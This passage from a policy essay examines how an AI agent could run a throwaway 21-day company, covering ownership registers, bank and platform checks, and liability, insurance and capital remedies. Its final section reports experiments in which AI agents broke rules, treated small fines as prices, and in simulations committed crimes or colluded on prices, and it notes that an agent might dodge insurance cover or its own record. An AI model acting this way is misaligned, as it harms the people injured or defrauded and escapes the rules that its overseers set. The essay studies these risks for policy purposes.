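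A British version of the 21-day company could trade for two weeks before its controller had to verify their identity. But it could not close by day 21, because a British company must stop trading for three months before it applies to close. That gives the registrar time to notice a missing controller and the bystander time to search for the director.

### The European Union closes and half reopens its registers

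A 2018 directive required EU countries to let any member of the public see who owned a company. In November 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck that rule down in a case about Luxembourg's register. It held that opening owners' personal details to everyone interfered with their privacy more than was necessary to fight money laundering. But it accepted that journalists and campaign groups working against money laundering have a legitimate interest in the information. Several countries shut their registers to the public soon after the ruling.

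Rules adopted in 2024 are based on that idea. Journalists, researchers and campaign groups can apply for access, as can people who are about to do business with a company and want to avoid money laundering. Countries had until July 10, 2026, to put the access rules into law. The formal notices Abbott Pugh reported, which the European Commission sent to 18 countries in September, concern rules on this access.

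A journalist investigating the battery shop would have a good claim to see its owner's name. The injured bystander has a weaker claim, because seeking compensation for a burn isn't obviously part of fighting money laundering. The bystander could point out that fraud is one of the crimes the rules are meant to prevent, but a registrar might not accept that a battery fire involves fraud.

| | Which companies report | Who can search |
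|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | About 28,000 foreign companies | Authorities, and banks with consent |
| United Kingdom | Nearly all companies | Anyone |
| European Union | Nearly all companies | Authorities, banks and people with a legitimate interest |

Privacy is a serious objection to the British approach, because a public list of owners can expose people to harassment or burglary. A register could reduce that risk by disclosing the owner's name to a claimant only after a complaint about the company, and the owner's home address only to a court.

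### How a correct entry can hide the controller

In December 2009, officials in Bangkok searched a plane leased by a New Zealand shell company and found North Korean weapons bound for Iran. Findley, Nielson and Sharman explain in their book, also called *Global Shell Games*, that the trail stopped at Lu Zhang, the company's nominee director. New Zealand law at the time required the company to name one director, and it had done so. Nobody ever identified the people behind the deal.

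Nominees defeat a register because an identity check shows only that the named person exists. The same problem weakens rules that require a human to answer for each company. If the founder of the 21-day company paid a student to be named as its owner, the student could pass a British identity check with a genuine passport. The check would at least lead the claimants to the student, who might know something about the founder.

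When companies own one another in a chain, every register entry can be accurate without identifying the person in control. Suppose the LLC belongs to a second company, which belongs to a third in another country. Each register correctly lists the next company, but the claimant has to make a new request in each place, under different rules and perhaps in a different language. A register of beneficial owners is supposed to spare the claimant this search by listing the human at the end of the chain, but it can do so only if the company reports that person honestly, since most registrars do not trace the chain themselves.

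Ownership thresholds leave another gap. If five friends each own 20% of a company, they are all below the usual 25% threshold, so none has to be listed on the register on the basis of ownership alone. In Britain the threshold is more than 25%, so four owners with exactly 25% each would also fall below it. Lowering the threshold to 10% would cover both groups, but a founder could respond by splitting the shares equally among eleven nominal owners.

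Ownership may be the wrong thing to measure. A founder could hold no shares in the battery shop, write the AI agent's instructions, and collect the profit through the second company's invoices. Most ownership rules also cover influence without shares, so this founder would count as a controller. But the registrar sees a list of shareholders and has no easy way to discover the arrangement.

AI also makes false identities easier to produce. An agent can generate a convincing picture of a passport, which might satisfy a formation firm that accepts ordinary scans. A notarized copy is harder to fake because another human has to look at the original. The drop in requests for certified documents, from 9.7% to 5.6% of approaches, is therefore more serious now than it was in 2021.

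### What an AI-run company would enter

In *AI, human accountability and company ownership* (ACAMS Today, 2025), Andres Knobel, who studies beneficial ownership at the Tax Justice Network, considers how an AI agent might form a company. Registration forms are based on the assumption that a person is involved. On the British form, for example, applicants give the name and address of each initial shareholder, and an agent officially has neither. Knobel thinks the agent could invent a name, impersonate someone, hire a nominee, or buy a shelf company.

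The right answer for the 21-day company is simple. The founder owns it and set the agent going, so the founder's name belongs in the register. The harder cases come from Bayern's techniques for removing people from a company:

- **The founder has withdrawn and the LLC has no members.** No one owns it, so the company could truthfully report that it has no owner.
- **Two LLCs own each other.** Each could name only the other.
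- **A human owns the company but never gives it instructions.** The entry would be correct, but the owner might know nothing about what the agent did.

Existing rules deal badly with companies in which nobody meets the ownership or control tests. FATF's standards tell banks to identify the senior manager instead, but that post may be empty in a company that an agent manages. Britain lets a company state that it has no registrable controller, although it still needs at least one human director.

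Knobel would require at least one human in every company and make that person liable when no other human is closely involved. He suggests that the person live in the country and prove their identity face to face, perhaps at a bank or police station. Countries could also have a licensed professional confirm that the person exists. Until officials can tell real videos from AI-made ones, he would suspend remote company formation. The check would apply again whenever a company changed hands, since an agent could otherwise buy one that had already passed.

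An in-person check would stop an agent from forming a hundred companies in an afternoon and prevent two companies from owning only each other. But it would also end the online formation that millions of honest founders use, and shut out founders who live abroad. A country could reduce these harms by asking for a visit only when the remote check raised doubts or when one person tried to register several companies in a month.

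Registries could also ask who deployed the agent, who is entitled to give it instructions, and who controls the company's bank account. These questions would identify a founder who owns no shares but writes the agent's instructions. Asking who can stop the agent would be less useful without a narrow definition, because the firm that hosts the agent and the developer of its AI model can often stop it too, and neither runs the company.

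An honest founder would enter the same name on both lines. If the founder lied, prosecutors would have a simpler case, because they would only have to show that someone else gave the orders and that the founder knew it. They would not have to establish what the agent intended or whether anyone could have foreseen the fire.

Keeping these entries up to date would be difficult. A sale of shares usually leaves a document, but control of an agent can pass to someone else with a password. An annual update would miss a company that lasts 21 days, so the duty to report would have to start when the agent did. (A register of agents, if one existed, could hold the same information.)

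### What FATF's standards require

The 2012 version of FATF's Recommendation 24, which Findley, Nielson and Sharman quote, called for "adequate, accurate and timely information" on who owns and controls companies. Since FATF tightened it in 2022, countries must make companies hold this information and must also have a public body hold it or use an equally effective method. Nominees must either hold a license or disclose that they are nominees and who appointed them.

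Other FATF recommendations require banks and formation firms to identify the person behind any customer that is a company and take reasonable steps to verify that person's identity. FATF cannot enforce any of this directly, but it evaluates countries and publishes the results, and a bad result can make foreign banks wary of doing business there. Spotlight on Corruption expects FATF's 2027 evaluation of Britain to focus on the company register, because FATF criticized the lack of verified information in its last evaluation, in 2018.

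The American exemption seems inconsistent with the 2022 standard unless banks' records are good enough to replace a register. The standard was also written for investigators, so it does not require countries to help someone like the bystander, who wants to sue.

### Five places to stop the 21-day company

The founder of the 21-day company must deal with at least five organizations before the first sale. All of them could ask who controls the company, but some could lose more than others.

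| Checkpoint | What it learns | Reason to look closely | Power to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company registry | The names of the LLC and its registered agent | Weak: the state collects its fees either way | Can reject incomplete papers |
| Registered agent | One human contact | Weak: it does not owe the LLC's debts | Can turn the customer away |
| IRS (tax number) | The human "responsible party" | Moderate: it wants to collect tax | Can reject an incomplete application |
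| Bank | Its main owners and a person in control | Strong: regulators can fine it | Can refuse or close the account |
| Payment platform | Who opened the account, and every order | Strong: it may have to pay refunds | Can refuse the seller or hold its money |

Delaware's registry acts first, but its staff receive no owner's name to check. A registered agent could ask for one, but an agent that charges a small yearly fee has little reason to investigate a customer who can go to a competitor. Licensing agents could change that, and the tax havens' results suggest that licensing can work if officials audit the agents.

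The IRS asks applicants to name the person who controls the company, and its rules prohibit naming a nominee. But an applicant abroad may not have an American tax identification number to check the name against. Federal law also keeps the application confidential, so the bystander could not get the name by asking the IRS.

Banks have more power than anyone earlier in the process, because a company can hardly trade without a bank account. Since 2018, a federal rule has required American banks to identify anyone who owns at least 25% of a company customer, plus one person with significant responsibility for running it. *Behavioral Institutionalism* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2021) tested how banks and other firms around the world respond to requests for anonymous access to the financial system. Roughly 13,000 of the requests in the second round of experiments were for bank accounts. According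 to Findley, Gullo and colleagues, banks barely distinguished between risky and ordinary customers.

This suggests that many banks collect the documents on a list without asking whether the customer makes sense, though not that a bank would open an account for anybody. FATF's executive secretary made the same complaint in 2019, when he described banks' checks as "a tick-box process". A company formed that week, with no stock and an AI agent as its manager, could have all the right documents.

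Payment platforms have the most direct financial reason to find out who controls a shop. At a typical card fee of 2.9% plus 30 cents a sale, the platform would collect $1,860 from the 400 orders before paying its own costs. If every buyer disputed the charge and the shop had disappeared, the platform could owe $60,000. Covering that loss would take the fees from about 32 honest shops of the same size. The bystander's injury costs the platform nothing, so it has no similar reason to check whether the batteries are safe.

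The bank and the payment platform keep their records after the LLC closes, so a claimant with a court order can get the founder's name from them if the founder opened the accounts.

If a nominee opened the company's accounts, the bank and the platform would have to look at what the company did instead of who owned it. A new shop that collected $60,000 in under three weeks and sent $55,000 of it to one supplier on day 20 would warrant a phone call. Even without knowing the founder's name, the bank could hold the payment until someone showed that the batteries had shipped.

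## Whether capital rules, insurance and fines deter disposable companies

A bank that holds back a suspicious payment can save some of the money after a company has cheated its customers. Legislators use capital rules, compulsory insurance and fines to give people a financial reason to prevent the harm. The strength of that reason depends on how much those people stand to lose, and the founder of the 21-day company put no money into the company.

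### The judgment-proof problem

A company that holds $5,000 and has a 10% chance of causing a $200,000 injury creates $20,000 of expected harm. It can't pay more than it has, so its own expected cost is only $500. A safety test that cost $2,000 and halved the risk would prevent $10,000 of expected harm but save the company only $250, so an owner who cared only about money would skip it.

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the general version. Let *x* be the cost of taking care, *p*(*x*) the chance of an accident, *L* the loss it causes and *y* the company's assets. The best level of care for society minimizes the first expression below. A company that must pay for every accident it causes, and that is indifferent to risk, minimizes the second:

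- *x* + *p*(*x*)*L*
- *x* + *p*(*x*)*y*

With *y* at $5,000 and *L* at $200,000, a dollar of care must prevent $40 of expected harm to pay for itself. The problem is milder under negligence law, because a careful company owes nothing. If the safety test counted as proper care, a company with more than $20,000 would buy it. Under strict liability, where even a careful company pays for harm, a company would need more than $40,000 before it would buy the test.

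Owners can choose how much their company holds in assets, which Shavell treats as fixed. In *The Judgment Proof Opportunity*, van ’t Veld, Rausser and Simon (1997) argue that owners who might face a large claim will pay out spare cash at once. If the founder of the 21-day company owns the supplier, the $55,000 payment was such a payout. At a 10% risk of the fire, it cut the company's expected cost from $5,927 to $427.

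### Evidence that firms shed liability

In 1973 Allied Chemical handed production of the pesticide Kepone to Life Sciences Products, a small company that two former Allied employees owned and ran. The plant contaminated its own air and the James River. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) fined Life Sciences $3.8 million when the company was worth $32, according to *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 1999).

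Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, found that small firms formed unusually fast in hazardous American industries between 1967 and 1980, when liability law was changing quickly. They focused on hazards that cause disease many years after exposure, by which time a small firm may have closed.

Hansmann and Kraakman, in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts*, read this as evidence that avoiding liability was the main motive for a "very large proportion" of the new firms. But they note that Ringleb and Wiggins do not report how many of these firms were subsidiaries of larger companies. Hamilton (1998), in *Taxation, Fines, and Producer Liability Rules*, shows with a model that stricter liability can shrink established firms and make room for new ones, even when every firm can pay its debts. A rise in small firms therefore doesn't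 prove that anyone was avoiding liability.

Alberini and Austin compared toxic spills across states from 1987 to 1995, as the number of states with strict liability for cleanup rose from 27 to 40. States with worse spills were more likely to adopt the rule. After allowing for this, they found that strict liability made spills less severe, and that the data were consistent with riskier work shifting to small firms. A later version of *Accidents Waiting to Happen* adds that the number of small firms had not necessarily grown. State totals can't show which companies moved work to which others.

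Shipping more closely resembles William Carlton's taxi business, in which each company owned two cabs. Single-ship companies owned 29.6% of the ocean-going tankers trading in the United States in 1980 and 45.5% in 1991, according to figures that van ’t Veld and colleagues cite. A 1990 law effectively removed the dollar limits on liability for oil spills, and some owners reorganized in response. But the figures start ten years before the law, so the law can't explain the whole increase.

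The best evidence comes from *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020). In *United States v. Bestfoods*, the Supreme Court made it harder to make a parent company pay to clean up an insolvent subsidiary's pollution. Some federal appeals courts had already applied a similarly narrow rule, so the decision changed little in their regions. Akey and Appel compared plants in those regions with plants in regions where parents had been easier to hold liable, using a sample of 6,953 parent companies.

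Over the next five years, plants whose parents gained protection released 5% to 9% more toxic waste into the ground than the comparison plants. They also cut production-related measures to prevent pollution, such as modifying equipment, by 15% to 17%. Output and employment did not change noticeably, so the extra waste probably came from spending less on prevention. The effect was concentrated in less solvent subsidiaries, as Shavell's model predicts.

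This design is much stronger than counting new firms, because the Court's decision changed the law for some plants and not others. But the plants had equipment to lose, and their owners had not set them up to disappear. The study shows that protected owners take less care, but it doesn't measure how many people would form a throwaway company. The 5% to 9% effect on factories is also weak evidence of how large the effect would be on a shop with $4,270.

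### What each remedy would change

The table applies four remedies to the 21-day company, which faces claims of $200,000 from the bystander and $60,000 from the buyers. The table assumes nobody recovers the $55,000. The insurance covers injuries but not refunds.

| Rule | Bystander receives | Each buyer receives | Most that a founder who disappears can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3,285 | $2.46 | $4,270 |
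| $100,000 of locked capital | $80,200 | $60 | $104,270 |
| $100,000 bond | $80,200 | $60 | $4,270, the premium and any collateral |
| Compulsory injury insurance | $200,000 | $10.68 | $4,270 and the premium |
| Unlimited liability for injuries | $200,000, if the founder is found and can pay | $10.68, if the founder pays the bystander | $4,270 |

Locked capital is the only one of these rules that reliably makes a founder who cannot be found lose a large sum. Even without the fire, refunds of $60,000 would exceed the $55,000 the founder moved, so the fraud would lose money without anyone having to identify the founder. Preventing carelessness takes less capital. About $40,000 at risk would make the $2,000 safety test worth buying, though that amount would cover only a fifth of the injury's cost.

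How long the capital must stay in the company matters as much as the amount. Delaware's AIC draft does not expressly require the member's own money to stay in. If the founder could withdraw the $100,000 on day 21, the same money could support 17 companies in succession in a year. If it had to stay for two years, the usual deadline for injury suits in many states, each company would cost the founder $24,000 in interest at 12% a year. A hundred such companies running at once would need $10 million.

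An honest founder would pay the same $24,000. Shavell objects that minimum asset requirements exclude people who could afford the expected harm but not the worst case. Someone who could set aside $20,000 for the battery shop's risk might be unable to raise $200,000.

A surety bond ties up less of the founder's money than a capital requirement, because the founder pays only a premium. At an assumed 2% a year, a $100,000 bond would cost $2,000 a year. The surety company can demand repayment after it pays a claim, but a founder who has vanished won't repay it. In that case, the bond compensates victims but doesn't deter the founder. A surety would try to avoid this loss by checking the founder's identity or asking for collateral, but full collateral would tie up the whole $100,000.

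Insurance helps the bystander more than capital rules or fines do. A company with few assets has little reason to buy it voluntarily, since 97.5% of the premium for $200,000 of cover would pay for losses that a company with $5,000 would never bear. If the law required this cover, a fair premium for a 10% risk of a $200,000 loss would cost the company $20,000, a third of the shop's sales. That might persuade the founder not to open the shop.

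Insurance can also make the founder careful if the insurer can check whether the safety test was done. If the insurer halves the premium for companies that test, the founder saves $10,000 by spending $2,000. If it can't check, the founder pays the same premium either way and has no reason to test. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds that compulsory insurance can weaken the incentive to take care when the insurer can't check.

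Unlike a battery test, an AI agent's future conduct is hard to verify. soniafpearson writes in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents* that insurers would have to estimate risk from an agent's logs, test results or model weights. They normally rely on a customer's past losses, but an agent might escape a bad record by taking a new legal identity. A capable agent could also arrange its harmful conduct to fall outside the policy, leaving victims without a payout.

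Insurers have started to treat AI as a separate risk. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies in January 2026. Armilla, a specialist firm, began offering cover for AI failures through Lloyd's of London in 2025. A battery shop with an ordinary policy could therefore have to argue with its insurer over whether a fire arose from the battery or from the agent's decision to sell it.

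Hansmann and Kraakman would instead make shareholders pay for a company's torts in proportion to their shares. Lenders and other contract creditors would still have no claim on the owners. The bystander could collect the whole $200,000 from a sole owner without piercing the veil. Ten equal owners would owe the bystander $20,000 each, which might mean ten lawsuits. The buyers have contracts, so they would gain only if the deception counted as a tort.

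Hansmann and Kraakman concede that personal bankruptcy would then limit an owner's liability. A founder with $40,000 in savings would still have far less to lose than the bystander, and a student posing as the owner might have nothing to lose. LoPucki's *Against Limited Liability* proposes making whoever controlled the company at the time of the wrongful act liable, whether or not they owned shares. That would help against a founder who hid behind the student. But the proposal covers only people who actually exercised control, not those who merely could have, so a founder who left every decision to an AI agent could argue that it did not apply.

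Verstein, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, would make the state that chartered a company pay what the company cannot. If Delaware had to pay the $255,730 that the 21-day company could not pay, it would need the charges from about 350 similar companies to cover that amount. Delaware would then have a strong reason to ask founders for capital or insurance.

A fine on the company adds no deterrence once its money is gone. Whether a regulator fined the 21-day company $10,000 or $10 million, it could collect at most $4,270. Shavell suggests that prison can deter people whose assets are too small for fines to deter them, but this requires a guilty human, which an M-corp would not have.

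### Whether an AI agent responds to penalties

Arbel and colleagues argue that AI agents holding money through an A-corp would obey the law to protect that money. *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents* sets three conditions for this to work: the agent must last long enough to suffer the penalty, it must value money, and a court must be able to seize its assets. An agent that pays for its own computing power may well value money, but the other two conditions are harder to meet when the company closes on day 21 with its cash elsewhere.

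The essay also warns that an agent that had treated a rule as binding might start to treat the fine as a price and ask whether breaking the rule is worth it. This is compatible with what Arbel and colleagues expect, since an agent that compares costs will obey the rule if the fine is large enough. The problem is small fines, and any fine is effectively small for a company with few assets, because it can't pay more than it has.

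*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested how stating a fine affected the behaviour of 12 models. It drew on a study in which more parents collected their children late after day-care centres began fining them for it. Each model acted as a company's purchasing assistant and chose a supplier of toner cartridges. The cheapest supplier charged $2,800, and the cheapest with a required environmental certificate charged $5,200.

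The table gives the percentage of choices that followed the rule for five of the models. The small fine was $2,400 with an "unlikely" audit. The large one was $7,200 with a "likely" audit, but its prompt also described the rule as not mandatory.

| Model | Firm rule, no fine | Firm rule, small fine | Optional rule, large fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 100 | 93 | 71 |
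| Gemma 4 31B | 100 | 48 | 48 |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 83 | 62 | 27 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 34 | 18 |

Seven of the 12 models obeyed the firm rule less often after the prompt mentioned a small fine, and five obeyed it every time in both versions. For Gemini 3 Flash, it looks as if the fine became a price for breaking the rule, but the same prompt also described enforcement as weak, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. Comparing costs doesn't explain the last column, where Gemini chose a certified supplier only 18% of the time, even though that was the cheaper choice once a likely $7,200 fine was counted.

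The model mentioned the rule in its stated reasoning in 96% of the study's more than 6,000 violations. A claimant who obtained an agent's logs might therefore find good evidence that the agent knew the rule it was breaking.

In *Business Arena*, Pan, Lian and colleagues (2026) had 15 models run a simulated import business using real product listings from Alibaba.com. The agents had to obtain approvals before selling in each market, and the simulation fined them for trading without one. The best model's shops ended with an average net worth of $188,488, and the worst model's with $20,856. Pan and colleagues list compliance violations among the weaker models' mistakes.

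The threat of fines therefore did not make every agent obey. But a weak model may break a rule because it overlooked a required approval, not because it judged the fine worth paying. Agents were also scored on their own shop's net worth at the end, so they had no reason to move money to a sister company before a fine arrived.

Three other simulations found little deterrence:

- **A society of agents.** In *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), one agent received 54 of the 57 sanctions and kept committing crimes. Its profile told it to create conflict. A single agent with such instructions is weak evidence about agents in general, but it shows how a prompt can outweigh a penalty.
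- **A contest for popularity.** In *MemeEconomy* (2026), agents chose harmful content 63.3% of the time after a moderator removed their last post and 34.5% after a round without a removal. Agents that often post harmful content also suffer more removals, so the gap doesn't show that punishment made them worse.
- **A pricing game.** In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), an AI "Warden" fined firms for keeping prices too high. This generally had only a minor effect. The fines amounted to a few percent of profits, which may have been too little to matter, and a study using a different market game found larger improvements.

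*Law in Silico* (2025) found the opposite pattern, with simulated crime falling steadily as the punishment described to the agents became harsher. But the agents were playing members of a human society, and a model can portray people who are deterred by prison without itself being deterred by a fine.

Real penalties also arrive much later than simulated ones. On the timeline used for the bystander's lawsuit, the court rules more than three years after the 21-day company closes. By then the agent that sold the battery may no longer be running, and a copy of it may be working for another company. None of these experiments includes both that delay and a founder who can close one company, open the next and rewrite the agent's instructions.

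A penalty can deter misconduct even if the agent doesn't fear it, as long as the founder does. A founder with $100,000 locked away could instruct the agent to sell only tested batteries, and could check the test results before the first sale.
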